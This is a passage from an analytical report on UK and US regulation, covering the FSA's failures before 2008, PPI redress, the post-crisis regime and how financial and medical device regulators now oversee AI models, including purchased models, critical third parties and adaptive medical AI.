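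The FSA could not punish RBS for the takeover afterwards either. Its lawyers accepted that RBS had investigated ABN AMRO inadequately but thought a case would have minimal chance of success, because no code or standard set out how thorough a buyer's inquiries had to be and RBS had done about as much as companies usually do in a contested takeover. The FSA had used its principles to fine Citigroup in 2005 for a trading strategy that no rule forbade, but a principle requiring care is much harder to enforce when most of the industry behaves the same way, since the firm can point to its competitors as evidence of what is reasonable.

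### Which failures came from principles

The rules on capital were detailed, and they failed badly. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders and absorbs its losses. An international committee of regulators in Basel had agreed a formula for how much a bank needed, which weighted each type of asset by its supposed risk. If the rule required capital worth 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets and gave mortgages a weight of 50 per cent, a bank with £100 billion of mortgages would count only £50 billion of them and need £4 billion of capital. Losses of just over 4 per cent on its lending would then make it insolvent.

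The FSA's review team found no evidence that RBS had fallen below the minimum capital requirement in force between 2005 and its collapse. Under the stricter definitions that regulators agreed in 2010, its ratio of the best-quality capital to risk-weighted assets at the end of 2007 would have been about 2 per cent. The new minimum is 4.5 per cent, and the largest banks need 9.5 per cent in normal times if they want to pay dividends freely. Northern Rock had looked even better by the old measure. In the summer of 2007 the FSA let it start calculating its capital needs with its own models, and the bank announced a higher dividend weeks before it had to ask the Bank of England for help.

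After the crisis, regulators raised capital requirements and set the first international minimums for liquidity, meaning the cash and easily sold assets that a bank holds to meet sudden withdrawals. The FSA estimated that in August 2008 RBS held between 18 and 32 per cent of what the new liquidity rule would have required, a shortfall of at least £125 billion. A duty to keep "adequate" resources could not have settled a disagreement that large. A well-chosen rule works better than a principle where regulators can measure the danger and agree on a safe level, although they learned that their earlier level was unsafe only through a crisis.

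The United States relied more on detailed rules and, as McCarthy's letter shows, had many more people supervising each large bank. Washington Mutual still collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in the country's history, and the government had to rescue Citigroup. The comparison is limited because Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose bankruptcy that month turned the crisis into a panic, was under a fairly light, voluntary supervision programme. But the American experience shows that more rules or more supervisors would not have been enough.

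Another failure was that no one was responsible for monitoring the financial system as a whole. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman at the height of the crisis, examined its causes in *The Turner Review* (2009). Mondo Visione's *The Financial Services Authority Publishes "The Turner Review"* (2009) lists three: imbalances in the world economy, financial innovation "of little social value", and serious defects in the rules on capital and liquidity. An exaggerated faith that markets would correct themselves lay behind all three. The Global Treasurer's *The FSA Publishes 'The Turner Review'* (2009) explains that Turner wanted regulators to take what he called a macro-prudential approach, which looks at dangers across the system as well as in individual firms.

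A bank can look sound in isolation and still be in danger because of what other banks are doing. A bank that needs cash can sell some of its assets, but if ten banks sell similar assets in the same week, the price falls and each of them is worse off than before. In autumn 2007 the FSA judged that RBS would run short of funds only in an extreme scenario, which it thought very unlikely. That might have been a fair judgement about a bank with a problem that other banks did not share. The FSA, the Bank of England and the Treasury divided responsibility for financial stability between them. According to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*, the three had recognised in 2004 that they were poorly prepared for the failure of a financial institution, but did not make preparing for one a priority.

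The principles-based approach was still at fault, mainly because the FSA too readily trusted managers to use their firms' freedom well. Sants said in March 2009 that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". In the same speech, reported in Professional Adviser's *FSA admits weakness of 'principles-based' regulation*, he called operating on principles alone "illusory". He kept the principles but changed how the FSA supervised firms. Supervisors would now judge senior managers' decisions for themselves, and Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009) quotes his plan to hire 280 extra staff, a 30 per cent increase in supervisory capacity. The FSA also began to interview candidates for the most important jobs at firms. By January 2010 it had interviewed 332 and rejected 25.

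Black goes further and suggests that the FSA's problem may have been too little principles-based regulation. She points to its work in the same period on the retail market, which serves ordinary customers. Relying almost entirely on Principle 6, the FSA made firms show that they treated customers fairly at every stage, from product design to complaints handling. Firms had to collect data on the results and use "mystery shoppers" to test their own sales staff. The share of FSA enforcement actions based on principles alone rose from 30 per cent in 2006/07 to 44 per cent the following year. Large banks faced no comparable pressure over their funding.

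She attributes the difference to politics. Retail customers are voters, and a British high-street lender cannot easily move to New York, whereas investment banking can. This is persuasive, although such arguments risk defending principles by calling every lax regime insufficiently principled. Black avoids most of that risk because both halves of her comparison involve the same regulator supervising under the same 11 principles, but with different intensity. The FSA also acknowledged that the same teams handled both kinds of work and that its campaign on fair treatment could draw them away from capital and liquidity.

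### Payment protection insurance

The strongest evidence for principles comes from payment protection insurance (PPI), which was meant to cover a borrower's repayments after illness or job loss. Banks sold enormous numbers of these policies alongside loans, mortgages and credit cards. PPI was very profitable, partly because many customers could never have claimed successfully. Some were excluded because they were self-employed or already ill, and others did not know they had bought a policy.

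In September 2005 Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with debt and consumer problems, formally complained to the Office of Fair Trading about the whole market for payment protection insurance (PPI). The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which had taken over the regulation of insurance sales that January, reviewed the market and fined a series of firms, including the furniture retailer Land of Leather, which paid £210,000. The FSA also fined the retailer's chief executive £14,000 for letting untrained staff sell PPI. According to Black, this was its first such fine on the head of a publicly quoted company. The fines were tiny compared with the industry's earnings, and complaints kept rising.

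In August 2010 the FSA told firms that, when handling those complaints, they had to consider the principles as well as the detailed rules on sales, and in some cases contact customers who had not complained. The British Bankers' Association went to the High Court to block these requirements. Under the FSA's own rulebook, customers could not sue a firm for breaching a principle, and the banks argued that a principle therefore could not oblige them to pay compensation by another route. They also argued that where the FSA had written detailed rules for a sale, a firm that followed them had done all that the law required.

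The court rejected both arguments in April 2011. The principles always applied, and the detailed rules added to them without replacing them. The ombudsman service that settles complaints about financial firms had to decide what was fair and reasonable in each case, and it could take the principles into account even though a court could not award damages for breaching them. A lender that gave a self-employed borrower every document the rules required, but sold him unemployment cover that would never pay out, could therefore still owe him his money back.

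The banks decided not to appeal. They had repaid more than £38 billion by the time the process wound down, after the August 2019 deadline for complaints. Detailed rules alone would probably have led to much smaller repayments, because banks could have defended many sales by showing they had completed the paperwork.

But five and a half years passed between the Citizens Advice complaint and the judgment, and almost 14 between the complaint and the deadline. Principles did little to stop the sales while they were happening. Compensation could still put most of the harm right, because the customers' losses were financial and the banks had records of who had paid. Neither would be true of a cyberattack or a biological weapon developed with the help of an AI model.

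### What replaced the FSA

The Financial Services Act 2012 abolished the FSA and divided its work between two regulators from April 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), now part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. A Financial Policy Committee at the Bank looks for risks to the financial system as a whole and can give both regulators directions. The split means a campaign on customer treatment can no longer take staff away from bank safety. It also means a large bank answers to both regulators, which have to coordinate.

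Parliament dealt with personal responsibility separately. According to the FSA's report, a bank's failure did not in itself make its leaders liable. A successful case required evidence that a particular person had been dishonest, incompetent or lacking in integrity, and important decisions in a large organisation often passed through several committees. The report discussed automatic penalties, such as banning the directors of failed banks, and strict liability for executives, which might have been unjust and put good people off the job. A parliamentary commission on banking standards took up the problem after the scandal over the rigging of Libor, a benchmark interest rate. Its 2013 report led to the Senior Managers Regime, which applied to banks from March 2016 and to most other financial firms by the end of 2019.

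The regime settles who is responsible before anything goes wrong. A regulator must approve each senior manager, and the firm must give the regulator a written statement of what that person is in charge of. If the firm then breaks a requirement, the regulator can identify the manager responsible for that area and penalise them if they did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to take. Parliament originally meant to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped the idea before the regime started, so the regulator has to prove that they did not.

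This is still a principle, since "reasonable steps" has no fixed list, but now a named person has a reason to worry about it and to keep evidence. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018. It found that he had not done enough to ensure that TSB managed its main technology supplier properly. The PRA could reach that finding without knowing how to build a banking system, but it needed a supervised firm with an identifiable person in charge.

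The FCA returned openly to regulating by outcomes with the Consumer Duty, which came into force in July 2023 for products then on sale. The Duty added a twelfth principle, that a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Under this principle, three broad rules require firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More specific requirements cover product design, price and value, customer understanding, and customer support.

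Much of this resembles the FSA's old campaign on fair treatment, including the demand for data on what happens to customers. The Duty goes further by requiring firms to prevent foreseeable harm, and a firm's board must review the evidence at least once a year. Customers cannot sue for a breach, so the FCA has to notice poor outcomes and act on them itself.

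## Financial regulators and AI since 2022

The FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England apply this post-crisis regime to AI and have written no AI-specific rules. Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector* reports that the FCA considers its existing rules sufficient and thinks relying on them is the best way to support growth and competitiveness. The Bank held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, and its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

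### Who is responsible for a purchased model

Suppose a British bank pays an American developer for access to a general-purpose model that runs on the developer's computers. The bank uses the model to run a chatbot for borrowers and to recommend which loan applications to accept. The developer then updates the model, which begins to misread the incomes of self-employed applicants, so the bank turns away people who could afford to borrow. The chatbot also starts wrongly telling borrowers in difficulty that they cannot postpone a payment.

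The Consumer Duty requires the bank to avoid causing its customers foreseeable harm. The FCA could make the bank put matters right and, in a serious case, fine it. The bank could not defend itself by blaming its supplier. Similarly, Legal 500 reports that in October 2026 the FCA and three other regulators said an AI agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it.

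The senior managers regime applies to the executive in charge of lending. If the bank had tested the model only before launch, the regulator could argue that the executive had not taken reasonable steps, as the PRA did over TSB's technology supplier. The PRA would worry more if the model instead approved borrowers who could not repay, because enough bad loans would weaken the bank. Both regulators also expect the bank to check its suppliers and to plan for losing them.

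The developer has none of these duties. It does not need a financial regulator's permission to train a model or sell access to it, so neither regulator can normally inspect the model or order a correction. The bank can complain, switch to another model or enforce its contract.

### Testing a model that the bank cannot inspect

Banks already have to control the risk that a model gives wrong answers. The PRA explained how in its 2023 supervisory statement, SS1/23. Its five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, model development and use, independent validation, and limiting the damage when a model is wrong. They apply to models of any kind, but Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the Bank of England deliberately included factors relevant to AI.

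Validation is the difficult part. A traditional credit model might add points for a steady income and subtract them for missed payments. The bank's validators, who did not build the model, can check whether the points for each item make sense and recalculate past borrowers' scores. They cannot do this with a typical purchased language model, because the developer does not disclose the model's inner workings or training data. Even with full access, they would struggle to explain a particular recommendation from billions of numerical settings. The developer may also replace the version they tested.

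Several participants at the Bank of England roundtables said that their traditional approach to validation would have to change as these systems spread. They wanted to put more weight on testing the results of the whole system, monitoring it in use and setting limits on what it can do. SS1/23 allows that change, but a detailed rule requiring validators to document the effect of every variable would not have.

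Testing a model's results also has limits. Suppose a fault affects one application in 5,000, and the bank tests the model on 2,000 past applications chosen at random. The test would have about a 67 per cent chance of missing the fault. If the bank handles 500,000 applications a year, it will treat around 100 people wrongly each year. It might find the fault if it keeps checking decisions after launch and somebody looks for the right pattern.

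### What firms told the regulators

The Bank and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in finance on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86 per cent used AI, compared with 75 per cent in 2024 and 58 per cent in 2022. Legal 500 warns that the respondents and questions have changed since the 2024 survey, and that most of the detailed results come from only 105 firms.

Even so, firms have come to depend more on outside suppliers. Third parties accounted for 17 per cent of AI uses in 2022 and about a third in 2024, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that third parties supplied 39 per cent of AI systems and 53 per cent of the systems firms considered most important.

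Firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. 77 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24 per cent did so for third-party systems. For their most important third-party systems, 81 per cent relied on contracts and assurances from the supplier. The firms were reporting to their own regulators, so they had little reason to understate what they knew.

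Many firms are trying to fill the gap through contracts. According to Lewis Silkin, they increasingly negotiate terms such as audit rights, information about training data and control over model updates. But a small lender will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

Firms also reported stronger controls before launch than afterwards. Human approval and supplier checks were common, but ongoing monitoring and periodic review were much less so. That is a poor arrangement when developers can change their models at any time. The harm is limited for now because most firms keep people in charge of important decisions. Although 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, only 2 per cent had given any of them broad autonomy.

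### The Treasury Committee's criticism

In January 2026, after an inquiry that drew 84 written submissions, the Commons Treasury Committee reported that the public and the financial system were "exposed to potential serious harm" and accused the regulators of a "wait-and-see approach". Among other things, it wanted the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud suppliers under direct oversight by the end of 2026.

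The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury rejected the description in replies that the committee published in April. Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* quotes Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, as saying that the Bank had "invested heavily" in analysing the risks. The PRA had made AI a supervisory priority for 2026, and the Bank was working with authorities abroad on simulations of AI agents trading in financial markets. The FCA said it had deliberately avoided "traditional methods of rules and guidance" because the technology was changing so fast. It agreed to publish examples of good practice, and did so in October.

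Breeden's defence fairly describes the Bank's research, but research and monitoring impose no new obligations. The committee's complaint about suppliers was its strongest, because Parliament had already given the Treasury power to deal with them and the Treasury had not used it. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia".

### The critical third parties regime

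The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure or disruption in its services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA can then make rules for the supplier, demand information from it and investigate it. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares the regime's six fundamental rules to the high-level principles that apply to financial firms.

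The regime grew out of concern about cloud computing, in which firms rent computers and software from an outside company. If many banks rent from the same company, a single breakdown can stop them all. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had concluded by 2022 that dependence on such suppliers needed attention, and HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) describes the government's plans as a response.

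| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The government announces that it intends to create the regime |
| 2023 | Parliament passes the Act |
| December 2023 | The regulators consult on their rules |
| November 2024 | The regulators publish the final rules |
| 1 January 2025 | The rules take effect, but the Treasury has designated nobody |
| October 2025 | A cloud outage affects numerous financial firms |
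| January 2026 | The Treasury Committee calls for designations by the end of the year |
| 13 July 2026 | Oversight of the first four suppliers begins |

The first designation therefore came about four years after the government's announcement and more than 18 months after the rules took effect. The next should be quicker, since the Act and the rules now exist and the Treasury can add a company with a short set of regulations. But the Treasury must first gather evidence and consult the supplier and the regulators, and the delay after January 2025 suggests this can take a long time.

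The four suppliers are the European or British subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026), the Treasury Committee welcomed the designations but said the government might need to add specific AI companies as finance uses more AI.

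Designating the developer in the lending example would help only partly. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that oversight covers only the resilience of a supplier's services to UK financial firms. The regulators could ask how the developer would keep the model available during a cyberattack and require it to tell banks promptly about a major incident. An update that crashed the banks' lending systems would be a disruption, but it is less clear whether the regime would cover one that left everything running and made the model slightly worse at reading the incomes of self-employed people.

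### The joint statement of May 2026

In spring 2026 the regulators turned their attention to cyberattacks on banks. Anthropic's Mythos model had found security flaws unnoticed for decades, and by mid-April major British banks were discussing it with regulators and national security bodies. On 15 May the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They warned that the most advanced models could already outperform a skilled practitioner in this field, working faster, more cheaply and on a greater scale.

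They told banks and other regulated firms to:

- make sure that directors and senior managers understand the risks well enough to set strategy
- plan spending with the threat in mind, including the danger from old systems that suppliers no longer support
- find and fix security flaws faster and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate
- keep track of outside software, including open-source code, and be ready to repair it
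- restrict access to networks and data, and consider using AI in their own defences
- prepare to respond to an attack and recover from it quickly

The advice is sensible, because a bank that repairs its software promptly is safer from any attacker, whether or not the attacker uses AI. In a closing note, the authorities said they did not intend to introduce new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless read the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to interpret the existing rules. This is the interpretive risk that Black described. A bank that ignored the advice would break no new rule, but after a successful attack it might struggle to show that it had complied with the existing ones.

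The authorities asked nothing of the companies that develop the models, and the financial regulators had no power to require anything of them. The regulators' operational resilience rules bind regulated firms, and in May the Treasury had not yet designated any critical third parties. Designation would not have solved the problem, because its legal test concerns disruption to services that a supplier provides to financial firms. A criminal who uses a model to break into a bank has not disrupted the developer's service, and the bank may not even be the developer's customer. In the lending example, the bank could at least demand better terms or buy a different model, but it has no such influence over a model that an attacker uses.

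The authorities could have invited developers to cooperate voluntarily, for example by giving banks early warning of a new model's abilities. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA has since called on AI providers to add clear disclaimers to the financial information their models give. A developer can decline such a request without breaking any financial rule.

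In September the FCA and the Bank published more detailed material on how firms were preparing for frontier models and using them in cyber defence. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* confirms that the material also contained no new rules or expectations.

### When many firms depend on the same model

A fault in a widely used model can affect many firms at once. If the model becomes unavailable, every bank that relies on it loses the service. If it misreads the incomes of self-employed people, several banks may wrongly refuse the same applicant. In financial markets, AI agents with similar models might all react to bad news by selling the same assets. Economists call this herding, and the Bank's simulations are meant to examine it.

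Firms already rely on a small group of suppliers. In the 2026 survey, the three largest suppliers of model access accounted for 54 per cent of the relationships firms reported, and the three largest cloud companies for 79 per cent. The nearest equivalent figures in 2024 were 44 and 73 per cent.

Supervisors who examine banks one at a time can check whether each has tested its model, put a named executive in charge and arranged a fallback, but they find it much harder to see how the banks' risks combine. Suppose ten banks each use an AI lending tool with a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault in any given month. If the faults are independent, the chance that five or more banks have one in the same month is about one in 40 million. If all ten use the same model and any fault in it affects them all, the chance is one in 100. Supervisors who looked only at each bank's own risk would see 1 per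 cent in both cases.

Fallback plans can also fail together. Each bank may sensibly choose a second supplier, but if they all choose the same one, it may not have the capacity to take them all on at once. Lewis Silkin reports that firms described many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans.

A shared model does not always make the financial system more dangerous. Banks give it different instructions and data and keep their own controls, so the same fault may affect them differently. One carefully tested model could also have fewer faults than ten poor ones. Sharing probably leads to fewer faults overall, but a greater chance that one of them affects many firms.

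Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Financial Policy Committee, took a fairly reassuring view in a November 2026 speech. He argued that people have always delegated work to agents whose aims differ from their own, and he did not call for new regulations on AI agents. He stressed governance, transparency and accountability, and wanted firms to ensure that their agents comply with existing rules. This is convincing for a bank and its own agent, but a bank cannot learn how other banks' agents will behave by governing its own well.

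The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, to consider how AI could change retail finance by 2030. The FCA published *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) on 6 July. Mills concluded that the principles-based framework "remains sound", and none of the firms he heard from wanted to change the senior managers regime's approach to accountability. But he concluded that supervision had to extend beyond individual firms to shared models, infrastructure and dependence across markets. One of his seven recommendations was to give supervisors AI tools that could find patterns no single firm can see.

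Another was to "secure and adapt" the boundary of the FCA's remit. Around 26 per cent of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, according to his research, although the usual routes to redress do not apply. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told MPs in October that a tool offering general information rather than an individual recommendation falls outside financial regulation. He thought any change was a question for society and Parliament that the FCA could not settle alone.

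Mills also noted that developers had released more than 20 frontier models since he began work in late 2025. The Treasury took more than twice that time to designate its first four suppliers after the rules came into force. The pace of releases strengthens the case for finding problems quickly, though Mills did not conclude that the FCA should hurry to write new rules.

The FCA is acting on six of his seven recommendations. It also plans to make firms report significant AI failures and near misses under its existing rules on major incidents. If ten banks reported the same error with self-employed applicants, the FCA might trace it to the model before any of the banks did. It could then tell all ten to stop using the model, though that might disrupt lending. It could order the developer to fix the model only if the Treasury had designated that company and the fault threatened the resilience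 of its service.

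## Medical device regulators and adaptive or general-purpose AI

Financial regulators authorise firms and then watch how they behave, whereas medical device regulators focus on the product. A company cannot lawfully sell a device until it has shown that the device is safe enough for a stated use, and for riskier devices an outside assessor must agree. When the company that trained a medical AI model also sells it, the regulator can demand evidence from that company and make it correct or withdraw the product. The FCA has no such power over the developer behind a bank's chatbot. But the device regulator's powers apply only if the product counts as a medical device, and a general-purpose model usually does not.

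### How device law came to cover software

Lawrence Tallon, head of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), told the BBC that medical device rules developed largely around products such as hip replacements, stethoscopes and plasters, according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. The law in Great Britain is still based on a 1993 European directive, which mentioned software only as something a device might need in order to work. A 2007 amendment made clear that a program could be a device in its own right. Software that looks for tumours on a scan is therefore a device even if the hospital runs it on an ordinary computer.

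Whether a program is a device depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the manufacturer describes in its labelling, instructions and promotional material. If that use is to diagnose, monitor, treat or prevent disease, device law applies. Software that merely reproduces a medical text is not a device, even if a doctor consults it while making a diagnosis, according to MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). The intended purpose also determines what an assessor should test, so a heart monitor for marathon runners needs different evidence from one for premature babies.

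How much scrutiny a device gets depends on its risk class, which in Great Britain is I, IIa, IIb or III. The manufacturer of an ordinary class I device itself declares that the device complies, and registers it with the MHRA. From class IIa upwards, an approved body, which is an independent and usually commercial organisation, must certify the device. The European Union has rewritten its 1993 criteria so that most diagnostic software needs outside certification, but Great Britain still uses the old ones, which leave a good deal of software in class I. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that many AI products are in class I on their makers' own declaration, and that the risks and benefits to patients are poorly understood as a result.

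Devices in every class must meet broad "essential requirements", which, unlike the UK's five AI principles, legally bind manufacturers. One is that any risk from using the device must be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to the patient. Technical standards supply the detail, much as in the tiered rulebook that Black favoured. Under the risk management standard, for example, a manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how serious each one is, reduces the risks and judges what remains. A manufacturer that follows a recognised standard is presumed to have met the matching requirement. It can choose another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough.

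This arrangement relies on assessors examining the product closely. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German assessor, TÜV Rheinland, kept certifying its quality system. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. An assessor who sees only an AI company's own test report is in a similar position. The Health Bill now before Parliament would allow a new licensing regime in which the MHRA could assess devices itself, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), though later regulations would have to settle the details.

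### Clearance by similarity in the United States

The American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), already does most of this work with its own staff. It requires the strongest clinical evidence for class III devices, such as replacement heart valves. Most class II devices, including nearly all medical AI, reach the market through the 510(k) route, named after a section of American law. The manufacturer picks a device already lawfully on sale, known as the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. This means the two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety question, and the new device must be at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

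Suppose a company has software that spots possible bleeding on brain scans and moves those scans to the top of a radiologist's queue. It can name an earlier product that does the same job, called a predicate, and compare the two on stored scans, so the company and the regulator don't have to argue again about whether reordering a queue is acceptable. When no predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can use the De Novo route, and its device may then serve as a predicate for others.

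Small differences can accumulate, so the tenth device in a chain may differ greatly from the first even though each was close to the one before. *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan and colleagues, 2017) traced 61 American mesh products back to two earlier ones, one of which its manufacturer had withdrawn from sale in 1999. It found that none of the 61 had a published randomised trial by the time of clearance. AI devices have similar chains of predicates. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter and colleagues, 2023) found that more than a third of the cleared AI devices had an immediate predicate that did not use AI.

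### Approving changes in advance

Manufacturers of AI medical devices usually freeze the model and change it only by issuing an update. Tallon says of AI products that "they learn, they adapt, they drift", but the first two verbs are a little misleading for most devices now on sale. A frozen model can still get worse if a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating a different mix of patients. Its manufacturer will then want to retrain it, but under the traditional rules a significant change needs a fresh application, which gives the manufacturer a reason to leave a mediocre model alone.

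The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA approves the plan together with the device. Changes within the plan then need no new application. Take the brain-scan software again, with invented figures:

1. The company lists its intended changes. It wants to retrain the model on newer scans and to support a third manufacturer's scanners. The software will still only reorder the queue, and only for adults. Letting it dismiss scans that no radiologist has seen would change the intended use and need a new application.
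2. It writes a protocol covering where the new scans will come from, how radiologists will label them, and how the company will keep test scans separate from training scans. The pass mark is that a new version must find at least 90 per cent of bleeds on each manufacturer's scanners, with no more false alarms than before.
3. It assesses what could go wrong. Training on the new scanners might, for instance, make the model worse on the old ones, so every test must cover both.
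4. The FDA reviews the plan and the device together, and authorises them.
5. A year later the company retrains the model. The new version finds 376 of 400 bleeds overall, or 94 per cent, but only 34 of 40 on the third manufacturer's scanners, or 85 per cent. It fails, and the company cannot release it for those machines.
6. After more training, the model finds 38 of 40 on a fresh set of scans from the same machines and passes its other tests. The company releases it, records the results and updates the instructions for users.

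The test included only 40 bleeds, so the last result, a score of 95 per cent, is compatible with a true rate as low as 83 per cent. A careful reviewer would have insisted on a larger sample at step 4, since the FDA may not look again before the update reaches patients. The plan is in effect a detailed rule that the company writes for its own product, so the FDA needs enough expertise to spot a lenient plan.

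It took the FDA five years and eight months to get from its first proposal to final guidance:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | The FDA proposes the idea in a discussion paper |
| February 2020 | It authorises heart ultrasound software with such a plan |
| December 2022 | Congress writes the plans into law |
| April 2023 | The FDA publishes draft guidance |
| October 2023 | The FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada agree five shared principles for the plans |
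| December 2024 | The FDA publishes its final guidance for AI devices |

The February 2020 authorisation shows that a regulator can try an approach before it has finished the guidance. Britain is further behind, since the MHRA helped write the shared principles in 2023 but promised its own draft guidance only by December 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026).

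In the meantime the MHRA has been experimenting with the AI Airlock, a sandbox it opened in 2024. Companies bring it products that the existing rules handle badly, and regulators, approved bodies and NHS staff work out together what evidence would be convincing. The first group included a system from Newton's Tree for monitoring other companies' AI in hospitals, and an assistant from AutoMedica that uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from official guidelines. Unlike the brain-scan software, the assistant can invent an answer that appears in no guideline. A place in the Airlock does not authorise a product for sale. The Airlock is valuable for what the MHRA learns from it. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that applications for a third phase opened in October 2026.

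### What testing AI devices have had

By mid-2025 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, most of them for radiology. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, or 56 per cent, and stated that there had been none for another 24 per cent. Of the 505, only 41 had a study that followed patients forward in time, 12 had a randomised study, and fewer than a third had results by sex.

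The summaries leave out much of what companies send the FDA in confidence, so these figures understate how well some devices were tested. Not every device needs a trial, either. Stored scans are a reasonable way to test software that measures the size of a heart chamber, but they are much less informative about a tool that changes what doctors do, because a doctor may come to trust it too much or start ignoring its alerts.

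*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, matched 950 devices authorised up to November 2024 with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices, about 6 per cent, accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

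The study cannot establish that poor testing caused the recalls, because it compared records and did not assign devices to more or less testing. Many of the devices were also new, and any recall of a device that has been on sale for less than a year is bound to be an early one, which raises the share of early recalls. But a recall happens only when somebody notices a fault, so the low total could mean that most of the devices work well or that nobody is checking closely. Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the FDA's database of reported harms and judged it inadequate for assessing the safety of AI devices.

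### When nobody adds up the warnings

Britain has already seen what can happen when medical products go on sale with weak evidence and are then poorly monitored. Baroness Cumberlege's review, *First Do No Harm* (2020), investigated pelvic mesh, the epilepsy drug sodium valproate and the hormone pregnancy test Primodos. Surgeons had used mesh since the late 1990s to treat incontinence and prolapse. Many women did well, but others had chronic pain, damaged organs or difficulty walking, and doctors often told them their symptoms were normal or imaginary. The government paused most of these operations in July 2018, about two decades after they became common.

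Cumberlege called the healthcare system "disjointed, siloed, unresponsive and defensive". Patients, surgeons, hospitals, manufacturers and the MHRA each had some of the evidence. But no register linked the women to the devices inside them, so nobody could say how many had been harmed. She wanted a database of implants, a thorough reform of how the MHRA handled reports of harm, and an independent commissioner to speak for patients. Henrietta Hughes became the first Patient Safety Commissioner for England in 2022.

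A fault in software is easier to correct than one in an implant, but it may be harder to notice. Suppose an AI note-taking tool leaves a drug allergy out of one summary in 2,000. A family doctor with 6,000 appointments a year would get about three of these summaries. She might miss all of them, and would probably attribute any she caught to bad luck. If 10,000 such doctors used the tool, it would produce about 30,000 faulty summaries a year, but only someone who collected reports from many practices could see the pattern.

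The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme collects reports of problems with medicines and medical devices, including AI devices. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, a summary of a 2026 consultation with 761 responses, reports that many clinicians did not know the scheme covers AI. Since June 2025, device manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their products and report serious incidents. These duties do not apply to the makers of many note-taking tools, because the MHRA has decided that those tools are not medical devices.

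### AI note-takers and chatbots

AI scribes, which the MHRA calls ambient voice technology, listen to a consultation and draft the notes. About 40 per cent of British GPs reportedly use them. Until July 2026 a supplier had to register its scribe as a class I medical device to appear on the NHS's list of self-certified products. On 29 July the MHRA announced that tools intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review were not medical devices.

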